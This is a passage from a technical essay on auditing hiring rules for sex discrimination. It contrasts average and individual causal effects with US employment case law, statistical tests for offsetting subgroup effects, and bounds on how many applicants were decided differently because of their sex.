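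The average is also a single number, so a regulator can set one limit for it, and it can be estimated relatively precisely. With 500 men and 500 women and acceptance rates near 30 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points. Splitting the same people into 20 equal subgroups raises the standard error to about 13 points in each, so an analyst could easily miss a serious effect or report one that is only noise.

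A clearly non-zero average direct effect is informative because, as Plečko and Bareinboim show, it means the sensitive attribute directly affects the decision for somebody. Discrimination that always runs in one direction, as it seems to for race in US hiring, will show up in the average given enough data.

None of this helps the people who lose from a rule with offsetting effects. Under the trained rule, a type 1 woman who would have been hired if she were a man gains nothing when a type 2 woman gets an offer. Adding up the effects makes sense when people share the total, as they do with a household's income, but these applicants have only their sex in common.

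Kusner and colleagues also object to constraining only the average, and they anticipate the reply that individual effects do not offset one another in practice. That reply is a claim about what would have happened to individuals, so it depends on the kind of assumption that using the average was supposed to avoid.

Nabi and Shpitser call human intuition the gold standard and reject any approach that gives counter-intuitive results in examples. They used that standard against criteria based on correlations, but it also counts against requiring only a zero average effect, because few people would call the trained rule fair to type 1 women or type 2 men.

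Most arguments for the average concern how well it can be measured, while the arguments against it concern what fairness is, so both can be right. A regulator can investigate when the average is far from zero without treating a zero average as proof that each applicant was treated fairly.

### What the US Supreme Court has decided

The same choice arose in US employment law long before it arose in the statistical literature. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers have repeatedly answered discrimination claims by pointing to their treatment of the group as a whole.

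The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to pay about 15 percent more into the pension fund than men, because women on average live longer and so collect benefits for longer. For women as a group, the extra benefits matched the extra contributions. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held the scheme unlawful. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote, "The statute's focus on the individual is unambiguous." Many women do not live as long as the average man, and those in the plan had paid extra for years of pension they would never receive.

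*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned gains and losses within one racial group. The state gave a written test to 48 Black and 259 white candidates for promotion to supervisor. About 54 percent of the Black candidates passed, against 80 percent of the white ones. From those who passed, the state then promoted 11 Black candidates (23 percent of the original 48) and 35 white ones (13.5 percent of the original 259), reversing the gap. When four Black employees who had failed the test sued, Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" showed there had been no discrimination.

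The Court rejected the defence by five votes to four, reasoning that the test had denied these employees the chance to compete and that promoting other Black employees did not restore that chance. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that because the plaintiffs relied on group pass rates, the employer should be free to answer with group promotion rates. Powell had a point about the evidence, since the four employees did not have to show that they would have passed had they been white. *Teal* therefore protects individuals without establishing how race affected any individual's result.

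In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination, Justice Neil Gorsuch described almost exactly the case of a zero average effect. An employer fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. The employer may treat men and women about equally as groups, but Hannah and Bob each lose a job partly because of sex. Gorsuch wrote, "Instead of avoiding Title VII exposure, this employer doubles it." He also cited a 1971 case in which a company refused to hire mothers of young children but hired fathers of young children. The Court let the claim go ahead even though most of the people the company hired for the job were women.

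The justices in *Bostock* disagreed about what to hold fixed when hypothetically changing an employee's sex. The majority compared a man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, compared gay men with gay women, whom an employer hostile to both would treat alike. The individual effect for the gay man is −1 in the first comparison and 0 in the second, so a court has to decide what to hold fixed before it can say whether there was an effect.

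*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) removed a requirement that had made some individual claims depend on evidence about groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had passed her over for one job and removed her from another in favour of gay colleagues. The lower courts ruled against her because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was an unusual one that discriminated against the majority. Statistics showing such a pattern could have met the requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously abolished it, holding that Congress "left no room for courts to impose special requirements on majority-group plaintiffs alone". The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

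### Rules that compare group rates

Some US rules do concern group rates. Under disparate-impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that excludes one group more than another, unless the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. Nabi and Shpitser stress that this is a guideline, not a legal test. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and the order left private lawsuits available.

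New York City's Local Law 144 applies the same arithmetic to hiring software. Employers who screen candidates with automated tools must have an independent auditor examine the tools every year and must publish the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, with groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, but not vigorously. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors had found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

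For the 1,000 applicants, the original hiring rule would have a ratio of 20/40 = 0.5, and the trained rule would have a ratio of 1. The auditor would not compare men and women within each job type, because the law does not require it.

A ratio of hiring rates near 1 does not even establish that the average effect is zero. In an example invented by Nabi and Shpitser, the sensitive attribute is a criminal conviction. An employer hires 5.95 percent of applicants with a conviction and 5.15 percent of those without, a ratio of 0.87, which would satisfy the four-fifths guideline. But nearly all the applicants with convictions are men, whom the employer prefers. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5 percent of people with a conviction and 12.5 percent of those without.

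### Where the legal and statistical questions differ

A court deciding a claim of intentional discrimination has to reach a conclusion about one plaintiff, even though the effect for that person is not identified. It can do so because it needs only to find discrimination more likely than not, and because it can use emails, testimony and the employer's changing explanations as well as hiring records. Group statistics are also admissible. In *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court said that a racially balanced workforce does not protect an employer from liability for specific acts of discrimination, but that a court may consider the balance when deciding what the employer intended. A zero average can therefore support an employer's defense, but it does not rule out discrimination against the plaintiff.

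An employer can also break the law when the effect of sex on each individual's outcome is zero. Since 1991, a plaintiff has been able to win by proving that sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. An employer who proves that it would have done so faces limited remedies and owes no damages, but is still liable.

Conversely, a rule can satisfy a statistical criterion by doing something Title VII forbids. In the coaching example, the counterfactually fair employer ranks applicants by X − A, which deducts a point from every man's test score. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores on the basis of sex or race. The employer would have to find a test on which coaching gives men no advantage, or estimate ability without using the applicant's sex.

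## Looking for opposite effects in records of past decisions

Suppose an auditor receives the trained rule's decisions on the 1,000 applicants, but not the rule itself. The records show 150 offers to men and 150 to women. To find out whether these equal totals conceal opposite effects, the auditor has to divide the applicants into subgroups, estimate the effect of sex in each, and test whether the estimates differ by more than chance. Because the effects could differ only in size, the auditor must also test whether some are positive and others negative.

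All of this assumes that men and women in the same subgroup are otherwise comparable.

### Choosing the subgroups

The auditor should choose the characteristics before looking at the results. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 45 possible pairs, and using all ten at once gives 1,024 subgroups, more than there are applicants. Someone who tries many divisions will nearly always find one that looks striking. An auditor who wants to search freely can do so in half of the records and then test any findings in the other half, though this leaves a smaller sample for the test.

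Good candidates are characteristics that might change how an employer treats men and women, such as the type of job or the office that made the decision. In *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) call the gap between fairness on average and fairness "in contexts that matter" Yule's effect, after the statistician Udny Yule, who described the underlying pattern in 1903. Yet when they set out the causal approach, they use the average of the subgroup effects to decide whether a rule needs correcting. An auditor who followed that advice would not correct the trained rule.

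Characteristics that sex itself influences, such as the number of children, are harder to use, for reasons that matter in the COMPAS case below.

### Testing whether the effects vary

Under the trained rule, 100 of the 250 type 1 men and 50 of the 250 type 1 women got an offer, so the estimated effect is +0.2. In type 2 the numbers are reversed and the estimate is −0.2. Each estimate has a standard error of

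√(0.4 × 0.6/250 + 0.2 × 0.8/250) = 0.04

The usual test for variation compares the estimates with their mean. If d is the estimate in a subgroup, s its standard error and d̄ the mean of the estimates, weighted by their precision, the statistic is

H = Σ (d − d̄)²/s²

If the true effect were the same in all k subgroups, H would follow a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two subgroups, H would then average 1 and exceed 3.84 only one time in 20. For the trained rule, H is 5² + 5² = 50.

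Effects that vary but average exactly zero must include both positive and negative ones, so an auditor who was certain that the average was zero would only need to show that the effects vary. In practice, the auditor only has an estimate of the average. With 1,000 applicants, its standard error is about three percentage points, so an estimate of zero is compatible with true effects of 0 for one type of applicant and +0.08 for the other.

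Some records contain a score for each applicant as well as a decision, and scores allow a more searching test. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, test whether an effect is the same for every individual. Applied to the effect of sex on a score, their method works like this:

1. Assume that being a man adds the same amount τ to everyone's score. Each person's missing potential outcome then follows from the observed one.
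2. Shift the men's scores by the estimated average effect and find the largest gap between the men's and women's cumulative distributions.
3. Reassign sex at random many times, work out the scores that each reassignment would have produced under the assumption, and recalculate the gap. The p-value is the share of reassignments with a gap at least as large as the real one.
4. Because τ is unknown, repeat this for the values in a 99.9 percent confidence interval, take the largest p-value and add 0.001.

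Suppose a program's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 for both sexes, but a standard deviation of 15 for men and 10 for women. The average effect of sex on the score is zero, but the effect must vary between people, because a constant effect would have left the spread unchanged. If an employer hired using a cut-off of 65, about 16 percent of men would pass but only 7 percent of women.

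The method can also test for variation that the chosen subgroups do not explain. Ding and colleagues applied it to a randomised evaluation of Head Start, the US preschool programme, using vocabulary scores for 3,586 children. After they allowed the effect to differ by age, earlier academic skills and whether the child was learning two languages, the p-value for the hypothesis of no remaining variation was 0.003. The test does not show which children gained more or less than others.

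The test also needs a lot of data. In simulations where the standard deviation of the individual effects was one fifth that of the untreated outcomes, the test detected the variation in effects 25 percent of the time with 400 people and 52 percent of the time with 800. When the standard deviation of the effects was half that of the outcomes, the test detected the variation 93 percent of the time with 400 people.

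The reshuffling in step 3 imitates a randomised experiment. With ordinary hiring records, an auditor can reshuffle sex only among applicants with the same characteristics, and must assume that these applicants are comparable. Ding and colleagues also caution that a constant effect may not be a meaningful hypothesis for discrete outcomes. For a yes-or-no decision, a constant effect could only mean that sex changes everyone's result in the same direction or changes nobody's. Even with scores, the method compares only the distributions for the two sexes, so Silva's standardised scores, which have the same distribution for both, would pass however much an individual's score depended on sex.

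### Testing for opposite signs

In 1985 the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test for treatments that help some groups of patients and harm others. It starts by dividing each subgroup's estimate by its standard error and squaring the result. The squares for the positive estimates go into one sum and those for the negative estimates into another, and the test statistic is the smaller sum:

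Q = min( Σ (d/s)² over positive estimates, Σ (d/s)² over negative estimates )

Q is large only when there is substantial evidence on both sides. The hypothesis under test is that no two effects have opposite signs, and the version of it that chance can most easily make look false has one subgroup with a huge effect and k − 1 with none. Each of those k − 1 estimates then lands on the opposite side from the huge one with probability one half, like a coin toss. This explains the formula for the p-value in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for a widely used statistics program:

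p = Σ P(χ²ₕ > Q) · B(h), for h = 1 to k − 1

Here B(h) is the probability of h heads in k − 1 tosses, and χ²ₕ is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom.

With two subgroups, p is half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds Q. The result is significant at the 5 percent level if Q is above 2.71, which happens when the two estimates have opposite signs and each is more than 1.645 standard errors from zero.

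For the trained rule, both sums are 25, so Q is 25 and p is about 3 in 10 million. If the auditor had records of only 100 applicants, with the same acceptance rates and 25 people in each combination of sex and type, the standard errors would be 0.126, Q would be 2.5, and p would be 0.057, just short of significance. The employer's original rule, with effects of +0.4 and 0, would clearly fail the test for variation, but Q would be zero if the recorded acceptance rates matched the rule exactly.

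*Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) describes a trial in which the two tests give different results. Surgeons cooled some patients during operations on brain aneurysms. Among men, 69 percent of the cooled patients had a good outcome, against 57 percent of the others. Among women, the figures were 64 and 66 percent. The test for any variation gave p = 0.03. But the women's estimate is only 0.4 standard errors below zero, so the test for opposite effects gives Q of about 0.15 and p of about 0.35. The trial therefore provides fairly good evidence that cooling affected men and women differently, but hardly any that it harmed women.

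A high p-value does not show that the effects have the same sign, either. Bayman and colleagues also analysed the trial with a Bayesian method, which put the probability of opposite signs at 16 percent before the data and 64 percent afterwards. But the probability that cooling helped one sex and harmed the other by a clinically meaningful amount, around ten percentage points each way, was practically zero. An auditor can likewise decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then calculate the probability of opposite effects of that size.

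Bayman and colleagues report that medical statisticians recommend testing for any variation in the effect before testing for opposite signs, and keeping the number of subgroups small. Both recommendations suit an auditor. The statisticians also recommend avoiding firm conclusions about subgroups when the overall effect is not significant. This makes sense for drug trials, where opposite effects are thought to be rare. But an auditor investigating a zero average starts with an overall effect that is not significant, and would never find cancellation by following this advice.

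### The cost of more subgroups

When an auditor splits a sample in half, the difference between the effects estimated in each half has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference of a given size therefore takes four times as many records as detecting an average effect of that size.

Dividing people into more subgroups makes each estimate less precise and a false alarm more likely. In the table below, 500 men and 500 women are split evenly into 2, 4, 10 or 20 subgroups. In half of the subgroups the rule accepts 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and in the other half these rates are reversed. The false-alarm column shows what would happen if sex had no effect. The last column uses a stricter threshold, the usual 5 percent divided by the number of subgroups, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5 percent.

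| Subgroups | Standard error in each | Chance of detecting the effect in a given subgroup | Chance of at least one false alarm | Chance of detection with the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | over 99% | 10% | over 99% |
| 4 | 6 points | 94% | 19% | 85% |
| 10 | 9 points | 61% | 40% | 28% |
| 20 | 13 points | 35% | 64% | 7% |

The joint tests do much better than separate tests because they pool evidence across subgroups. With the 20 subgroups in the last row, the test for variation would succeed more than 99 percent of the time and the Gail–Simon test about 90 percent of the time. The auditor could then be confident that the rule favours men in some subgroups and women in others, without knowing which subgroups are which.

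Pooling works less well when few subgroups are affected. If only one of the 20 had an effect of +0.2 and one an effect of −0.2, the test would detect the variation only about 20 percent of the time. The range test, which uses only the most positive and most negative estimates, is designed for such cases. According to Bayman and colleagues, its inventors expected it to be more powerful than the Gail–Simon test when a treatment harms only a few subgroups and benefits most others, or the reverse.

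The Gail–Simon test uses a higher threshold when there are more subgroups, because even if sex had no effect in any subgroup, about half of the estimates would be negative by chance, and the sum of their squares would tend to grow with the number of subgroups. With 20 subgroups, Q has to exceed about 18.6.

### Callbacks from 108 large employers

Kline and colleagues assigned names at random, so they did not have to assume that their male and female applicants were comparable. They applied for up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and usually sent eight applications per vacancy. They sent 83,643 applications in total, and employers responded to 24 percent of them within 30 days. A female name raised the chance of a response by 0.02 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3, which rules out an average gap larger than about 0.6 points in either direction.

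Here the subgroups are companies. The test for variation gave a statistic of 205, compared with about 107 expected by chance for 108 companies. The gap between the sexes therefore varied between employers, but the estimated gaps exaggerate how much. For a company that received 1,000 applications and answered 24 percent of them, the standard error of the gap is roughly 2.7 percentage points if the responses are independent. The estimates would differ by about that much even if every company treated men and women identically.

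To remove this noise, the researchers subtracted it from the variance:

real variance ≈ variance of the estimated gaps − average squared standard error

The square root of the result is the standard deviation of 2.7 points mentioned earlier. Noise also inflates averages of absolute effects, but correcting for it is harder in that case.

Kline and colleagues also checked the figure by comparing each company's gaps across waves of applications and across US states. They had sent the applications in up to five waves, and the noise in one wave is independent of the noise in the next. If a company's gap in one wave predicts its gap in another, the cause must be something lasting about the company. The covariance between waves implied a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the covariance between states implied 2.7. If the spread had come only from noise, both estimates would have been close to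 zero.

Separate tests for each direction gave strong evidence that some companies discriminated against men (p < 0.01) and borderline evidence that some discriminated against women (p = 0.05). The near-zero average also suggests that some companies discriminated against women, since the average could hardly be near zero if some companies favoured women and none favoured men.

Identifying the companies was much harder. Fourteen of the 108 had a gap that was significant at the 5 percent level, but chance alone would produce about five. When the researchers limited the expected share of false alarms to 5 percent, only the company mentioned earlier remained. Eight remained when they calculated the p-values by reshuffling the sex labels, which tests the stricter hypothesis that sex influenced none of a company's decisions.

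Opposite effects may also have occurred between groups of applicants. A female name raised the response rate by 0.72 points (standard error 0.42) for applicants with distinctively white names and lowered it by 0.69 points (standard error 0.41) for those with distinctively Black names. The Gail–Simon test gives a Q of 2.84 and a p-value of 0.046, which is barely significant. However, sex was one of eight characteristics whose effects Kline and colleagues compared between white and Black names, and the joint test of all eight differences gave p = 0.065. An auditor should try to confirm such a result with new data.

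### Sex and the COMPAS score

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* used court records, in which nothing was randomised, and allowed for unmeasured common causes, so even unlimited data may determine only a range for an effect. The researchers first used an algorithm to find causal graphs compatible with the data, then used background knowledge to rule some out, such as that charges cannot change a person's sex. They then drew thousands of complete causal models, including hidden factors, that fit the graph and the records. Each model implies a value for the effect, and the reported interval contains the middle 95 percent of 4,000 draws.

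The outcome was a risk score above 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how the probability of such a score would change for women if they had been men:

| Current charge | Two or fewer prior charges | More than two prior charges |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 0.079 to 0.474 | −0.356 to 0.066 |
| Felony | −0.063 to 0.310 | −0.408 to −0.020 |

The ranges lie mostly above zero for groups with fewer prior charges and mostly below zero for groups with more, but only the two quoted earlier, at the top left and bottom right, exclude zero. Those two groups differ in both characteristics, so their ranges do not show that the effect changes sign among women facing the same kind of charge.

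The upper limit of −0.020 is also less certain than it looks. In a check on the sampling, the share of women with high scores mostly ranged from 30 to 36 percent across the simulated models, compared with an actual share of 31.5 percent. An error of a few points could move the upper limit above zero.

The choice of subgroups may explain part of the pattern. In the researchers' graph, sex does not affect the score directly, so any effect has to go through the current charge or the prior charges. They recorded prior charges in two categories. If a woman in the higher category had been a man, her category could only have stayed the same or gone down, while for a woman in the lower category it could only have stayed the same or gone up. If more prior charges lead to higher scores, the effect through prior charges can therefore never be positive for women in the higher category or negative for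 women in the lower one. Opposite signs could appear even if COMPAS treated every record the same way, because the researchers divided the women by something that sex influences.

More records would not resolve the question, because much of the width comes from not knowing the hidden factors. The study describes its results for sex as inconclusive.

### When the tests find nothing

An auditor who finds no variation should report how large an effect could have gone undetected. With 25 men and 25 women in a subgroup and acceptance rates near 30 percent, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 25 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero does not rule out a large effect in either direction.

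Larger samples reduce that uncertainty, but they do not add information that the files lack. If the files omitted the type of job, the trained rule's decisions would look fair however many applicants there were. Both sexes would have acceptance rates of about 30 percent in every subgroup defined by age, region or anything else unrelated to the type of job. Unrecorded differences between men and women can also hide an effect. If the female applicants were better qualified in ways the files do not show, equal acceptance rates would conceal discrimination against them.

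Experiments with invented applicants avoid the second problem, but they cover only part of the hiring process. Kline and colleagues point out that such experiments may miss bias that appears after the first contact, or among applicants who are more or less qualified than those tested.

Effects can cancel inside a subgroup, as they do with the employer who judges type 2 men on references and type 2 women on test scores. No test that uses only the decisions, sex and type of job can detect these effects.

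## Bounding how many people would have been decided differently

The simplest remedy for cancellation is to ignore the sign of each person's effect before averaging. With yes-or-no decisions, the absolute value of an individual effect is 1 for anyone whose decision depends on their sex and 0 for everyone else. The mean of these ones and zeros is a proportion:

E|Y(1) − Y(0)| = P(Y(1) ≠ Y(0))

Chikahara and colleagues use the term "probability of individual unfairness" for the share of people who would have received a different decision if their sex had been different. This share is 5 in 24 for the invented applicants in the first table and 12 in 20 for the transplant family, whose average effect was zero. Positive and negative effects cannot cancel out in this share, so if it is zero, sex changed practically nobody's decision.

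Records of past decisions give a range for the share of people who would have been decided differently, but they do not determine its exact value. Chikahara and colleagues consider averaging absolute effects but reject the idea for that reason.

### Two employers with identical records

The rule trained on the 1,000 applicants accepts 30 percent of men and 30 percent of women. Suppose an auditor knows only these two rates, and that men and women are comparable. One possibility is that sex makes no difference to anybody:

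| | Rejection as a man | Offer as a man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection as a woman | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Offer as a woman | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Another is that sex decides the outcome for 60 percent of applicants:

| | Rejection as a man | Offer as a man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection as a woman | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Offer as a woman | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

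In this case every offer goes to someone whom the employer would have rejected if they had been the other sex. Both tables have the same totals, which are all the auditor can estimate, however many records there are. A randomised experiment has the same limitation if each application is sent under only one name.

### From two acceptance rates to a range

Let α be the share of applicants who would get an offer as women, β the share who would get one as men, and p the share who would get one either way. Then α − p would get an offer only as women and β − p only as men, so

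share decided differently = (α − p) + (β − p) = α + β − 2p

Only p is unknown. It cannot be larger than α or β, because everyone who would get an offer either way belongs to both groups. If α and β add up to more than 1, the two groups must also overlap by at least α + β − 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of p into the formula gives

|α − β| ≤ share decided differently ≤ min(α + β, 2 − α − β)

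Chikahara and colleagues prove these bounds in an appendix. They apply the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which are used when the distribution of each of two quantities is known but their joint distribution is not. The bounds can't be narrower without more information, because each one is reached by a joint table that fits the records perfectly.

With both rates at 30 percent, the range is 0 to 60 percent. With both at 50 percent, it is 0 to 100 percent, so knowing the rates does not narrow it. When the average effect is zero, α equals β, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is small when nearly everyone gets the same decision. If an employer accepts 2 percent of each sex, at most 4 percent of applicants would have been decided differently had their sex been different, though even then every offer might depend on the applicant's sex.

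The auditor can do better by working out the range for each type of applicant and averaging:

| | Offers as women (α) | Offers as men (β) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Type 2 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Average of the two types | | | 20% | 60% |
| Overall rates only | 30% | 30% | 0% | 60% |

At least 200 of the 1,000 applicants would therefore have received a different decision as the other sex. The new lower bound, as a share of applicants, always equals the mean absolute subgroup effect, because the lower bound in each subgroup is |α(x) − β(x)|, the size of τ(x). Opposite effects within a subgroup still cancel, so the bound can be lower than the true share but never higher.

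The upper bound is unchanged because α and β add up to 60 percent in both types. It falls when a characteristic divides people into subgroups with high and low acceptance rates. Suppose an employer accepts half of all applicants of each sex, taking 90 percent of those with experience and 10 percent of those without. The overall rates alone would allow up to 100 percent of applicants to be decided differently, but the rates within each subgroup allow at most 20 percent.

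The employer's original rule, with subgroup effects of +0.4 and 0, also has a range of 20 to 60 percent. Training reduced the average effect from 0.2 to zero without changing either bound. Even the rule that accepts 30 percent of applicants regardless of sex or type has an upper bound of 60 percent if the auditor sees only its decisions. A high upper bound is therefore not evidence of discrimination, since it can occur just because the recorded characteristics poorly predict who gets an offer.

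The same bounds apply when some pathways are fair. In that case, β is the share who would get an offer if sex changed only along the unfair pathways. The auditor should form subgroups from characteristics that sex does not influence, such as qualifications. Unmeasured common causes may leave α and β uncertain, which widens the range. If the auditor knows only that each lies between 25 and 35 percent, the share decided differently could be anywhere from 0 to 70 percent.

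### Counting only the people who lose

Some people benefit from having the decision about them depend on their sex. The share disadvantaged includes only rejected women who would have got an offer as men and rejected men who would have got one as women.

Kallus derived bounds for a closely related quantity, the share of people who would do worse if everyone switched from one treatment to another. If the "switch" is from being a woman to being a man, the people who do worse are those who would get an offer only as women. Their share is at least

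E[max(−τ(X), 0)]

and at most

E[min(α(X), 1 − β(X))]

The lower bound on the number of people who would get an offer as women but be rejected as men is the sum of the effects in subgroups where men do worse on average. The upper bound holds because these people belong to both the group that would get an offer as women and the group that would be rejected as men, so they cannot outnumber either group.

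For the share disadvantaged, the auditor applies these bounds to the actual men and the mirror-image bounds to the actual women. Under the trained rule, this gives:

| | Applicants | Fewest disadvantaged | Most disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 women | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| Type 1 men | 250 | 0 | 50 |
| Type 2 women | 250 | 0 | 50 |
| Type 2 men | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |

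Between 10 and 30 percent of applicants got the worse decision because of their sex. Even in the best case, 50 women of type 1 and 50 men of type 2 lost an offer this way. Kallus suggests starting any further investigation with the subgroups whose average effect is negative, but the auditor cannot tell from the bounds which people in those subgroups were harmed.

### When the range shrinks to one number

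Kallus also proved that unlimited data would determine the share harmed by a switch if and only if, in practically every subgroup, the outcome is certain under at least one of the treatments. For hiring, this means the employer accepts all or none of the women with characteristics x, or all or none of the men. If the employer rejects all the women in a subgroup, any man who gets an offer there would have lost it as a woman, so the share harmed is known. When the outcome is uncertain for both women and men, the gap between the two bounds in a subgroup is the smallest of α, 1 − α, β and 1 − β. The gap is 0.2 for both types of applicant.

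The same condition settles the share decided differently, because

share decided differently = average effect + 2 × share who would get an offer only as women

The analyst can estimate the average effect and needs only one more number to work out the proportions of applicants with effects of +1, −1 and 0.

Better records can narrow the bounds. For the employer who judges type 2 men on references and type 2 women on test scores, the acceptance rates alone put the share of people who would have been decided differently between 0 and 60 percent. If the files also contain references and scores, we can divide applicants into subgroups in which the employer accepts either everyone or no one of a given sex, and both bounds then equal the true figure of 42 percent.

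Most records are less informative than that, but they can still narrow the range. In a simulation, Kallus varied how well people's characteristics predicted their outcomes. When the characteristics predicted nothing, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. As they became more predictive, the range shrank toward 25 percent.

Kallus then applied the method to a large French experiment on help for unemployed people. Participants received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private provider, and the outcome was whether they had a job within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling would have a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might make the change, especially if it also saved money.

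The lower bound on the share harmed was zero when Kallus used no characteristics of the job seekers. Including the characteristics recorded before the experiment raised both the lower bound and the lower end of its confidence interval above zero, even though those characteristics were not very informative. The same happened for a change from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Each of these changes would therefore leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work.

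An auditor of hiring records could reach a similar conclusion about a rule with a zero average effect. The French evidence is stronger in one respect, because the experimenters assigned the programmes at random, whereas the auditor has to assume that men and women with the same records are comparable. The experimenters and the auditor both have to estimate the bounds from a limited sample, which is harder than calculating them from known rates.

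### Decisions that depend partly on chance

Suppose the auditor learns that job type and sex are all that matter to the trained rule, and that the rest is a lottery. The program makes an offer if the number it draws for an applicant, between 0 and 1, is below the acceptance rate for that sex and type. The share decided differently still depends on which number it would have drawn for the same applicant as the other sex:

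| Number drawn for the other sex | Offer either way | Share decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 20% | 20% |
| A new, independent number | 8% | 44% |
| One minus the original number | 0% | 60% |

If the two decisions are drawn independently, the chance of an offer both times is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 in each type, so the chance that the decisions differ is 0.2 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.44. Chikahara and colleagues prove that the true share of people decided differently is never more than twice this independent-draws figure. Here that gives a bound of 88 percent, which is much looser than the 60 percent bound, but its formula is convenient as a training penalty.

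Real software could work in either of the first two ways. If a program assigns numbers from a list in the order applications arrive, an applicant's number doesn't depend on their sex. If it computes the number by scrambling the full text of the application, changing "female" to "male" will produce an unrelated number.

People disagree about whether a different draw is in itself unfair. The main definition of Kusner and colleagues compares only chances, so two separate lotteries with the same odds satisfy it. They contrast their approach with an example in a textbook by Pearl and coauthors, which calculates the probability that the decision a person actually received would have been different. For a type 1 woman whom the program rejected, the probability that she would have got an offer as a man is 25 percent if the number stays the same, 40 percent if the program draws a new one, and at most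 50 percent under any assumption consistent with the acceptance rates.

A fresh draw that turns an offer into a rejection does violate the strict version. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) illustrates this version with an arrestee who should receive the same decision even if they belonged to a different racial group.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show what can go wrong when every difference between two draws counts as a gain or a loss to somebody. In their example, a person has to play Russian roulette with one bullet in either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun. The seven-chamber gun is safer, but if the outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching to it would "save" the player with probability 6/42 and "kill" the player with probability 5/42. Someone who follows "first, do no harm" might count a death caused by switching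 as twice as bad as a death prevented. The value of switching is then 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so this person would stay with the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid this conclusion by averaging over chance within each person before comparing the options. Everyone's probability of survival rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so nobody is harmed. But they do not think this approach is always right. In their second example, one snakebite antidote fails for the one-sixth of the population who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails for the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as in the roulette example, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved.

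The hiring examples differ in the same way. The employer who judges men on references and women on test scores resembles the snakebite case, because an applicant with strong references and weak scores really does lose by being a woman. Two independent lotteries with 30 percent odds resemble the roulette case. In both hiring examples, 42 percent of applicants would have been decided differently.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends counting each person's gains and losses even when outcomes involve chance. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki prove that this is consistent with the standard axioms of rational choice, provided the decision-maker ranks combinations of potential outcomes and not just the outcomes that occur. They also show that averaging over chance first, as Gelman and Mikhaeil propose, removes the special weight on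 harm that the method was supposed to preserve.

Koch and colleagues apply the numbers from the roulette example to a bail hearing, where the preference looks more sensible. About 86 percent of arrestees would avoid rearrest if the judge imposed cash bail, and about 83 percent would if the judge simply released them. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14 percent but causes one for 12 percent. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes than to the harm it prevents. However, whether someone is rearrested presumably depends a good deal on their circumstances, which makes this case more like the snakebite example than the roulette one. Koch and colleagues show that it is coherent to count a different draw as an injury, but that alone does not give a regulator a reason to do so.

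The case for comparing chances seems stronger for a genuine lottery, because an applicant has no claim to a particular random number. If the odds are the same for both sexes, it is hard to say what anyone has lost. This does not excuse the trained rule, which gives type 1 women a 20 percent chance and type 1 men a 40 percent chance. If job type, sex and chance are all that matter, the average difference between a person's chances as a man and as a woman is 20 percentage points, the same as the lower bound. The dispute is only about the other 24 points that independent draws would add.

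When people make decisions, what looks like chance is often the effect of factors missing from the files. An interviewer who accepts 30 percent of applicants with identical records is probably not choosing among them at random. Gelman and Mikhaeil add an intermediate case, in which a company loses every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by six. The rule involves no chance, but the number is unrelated to anything relevant about the customer, so they think it could make sense to treat the loss as random.

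### Assumptions that give an exact figure

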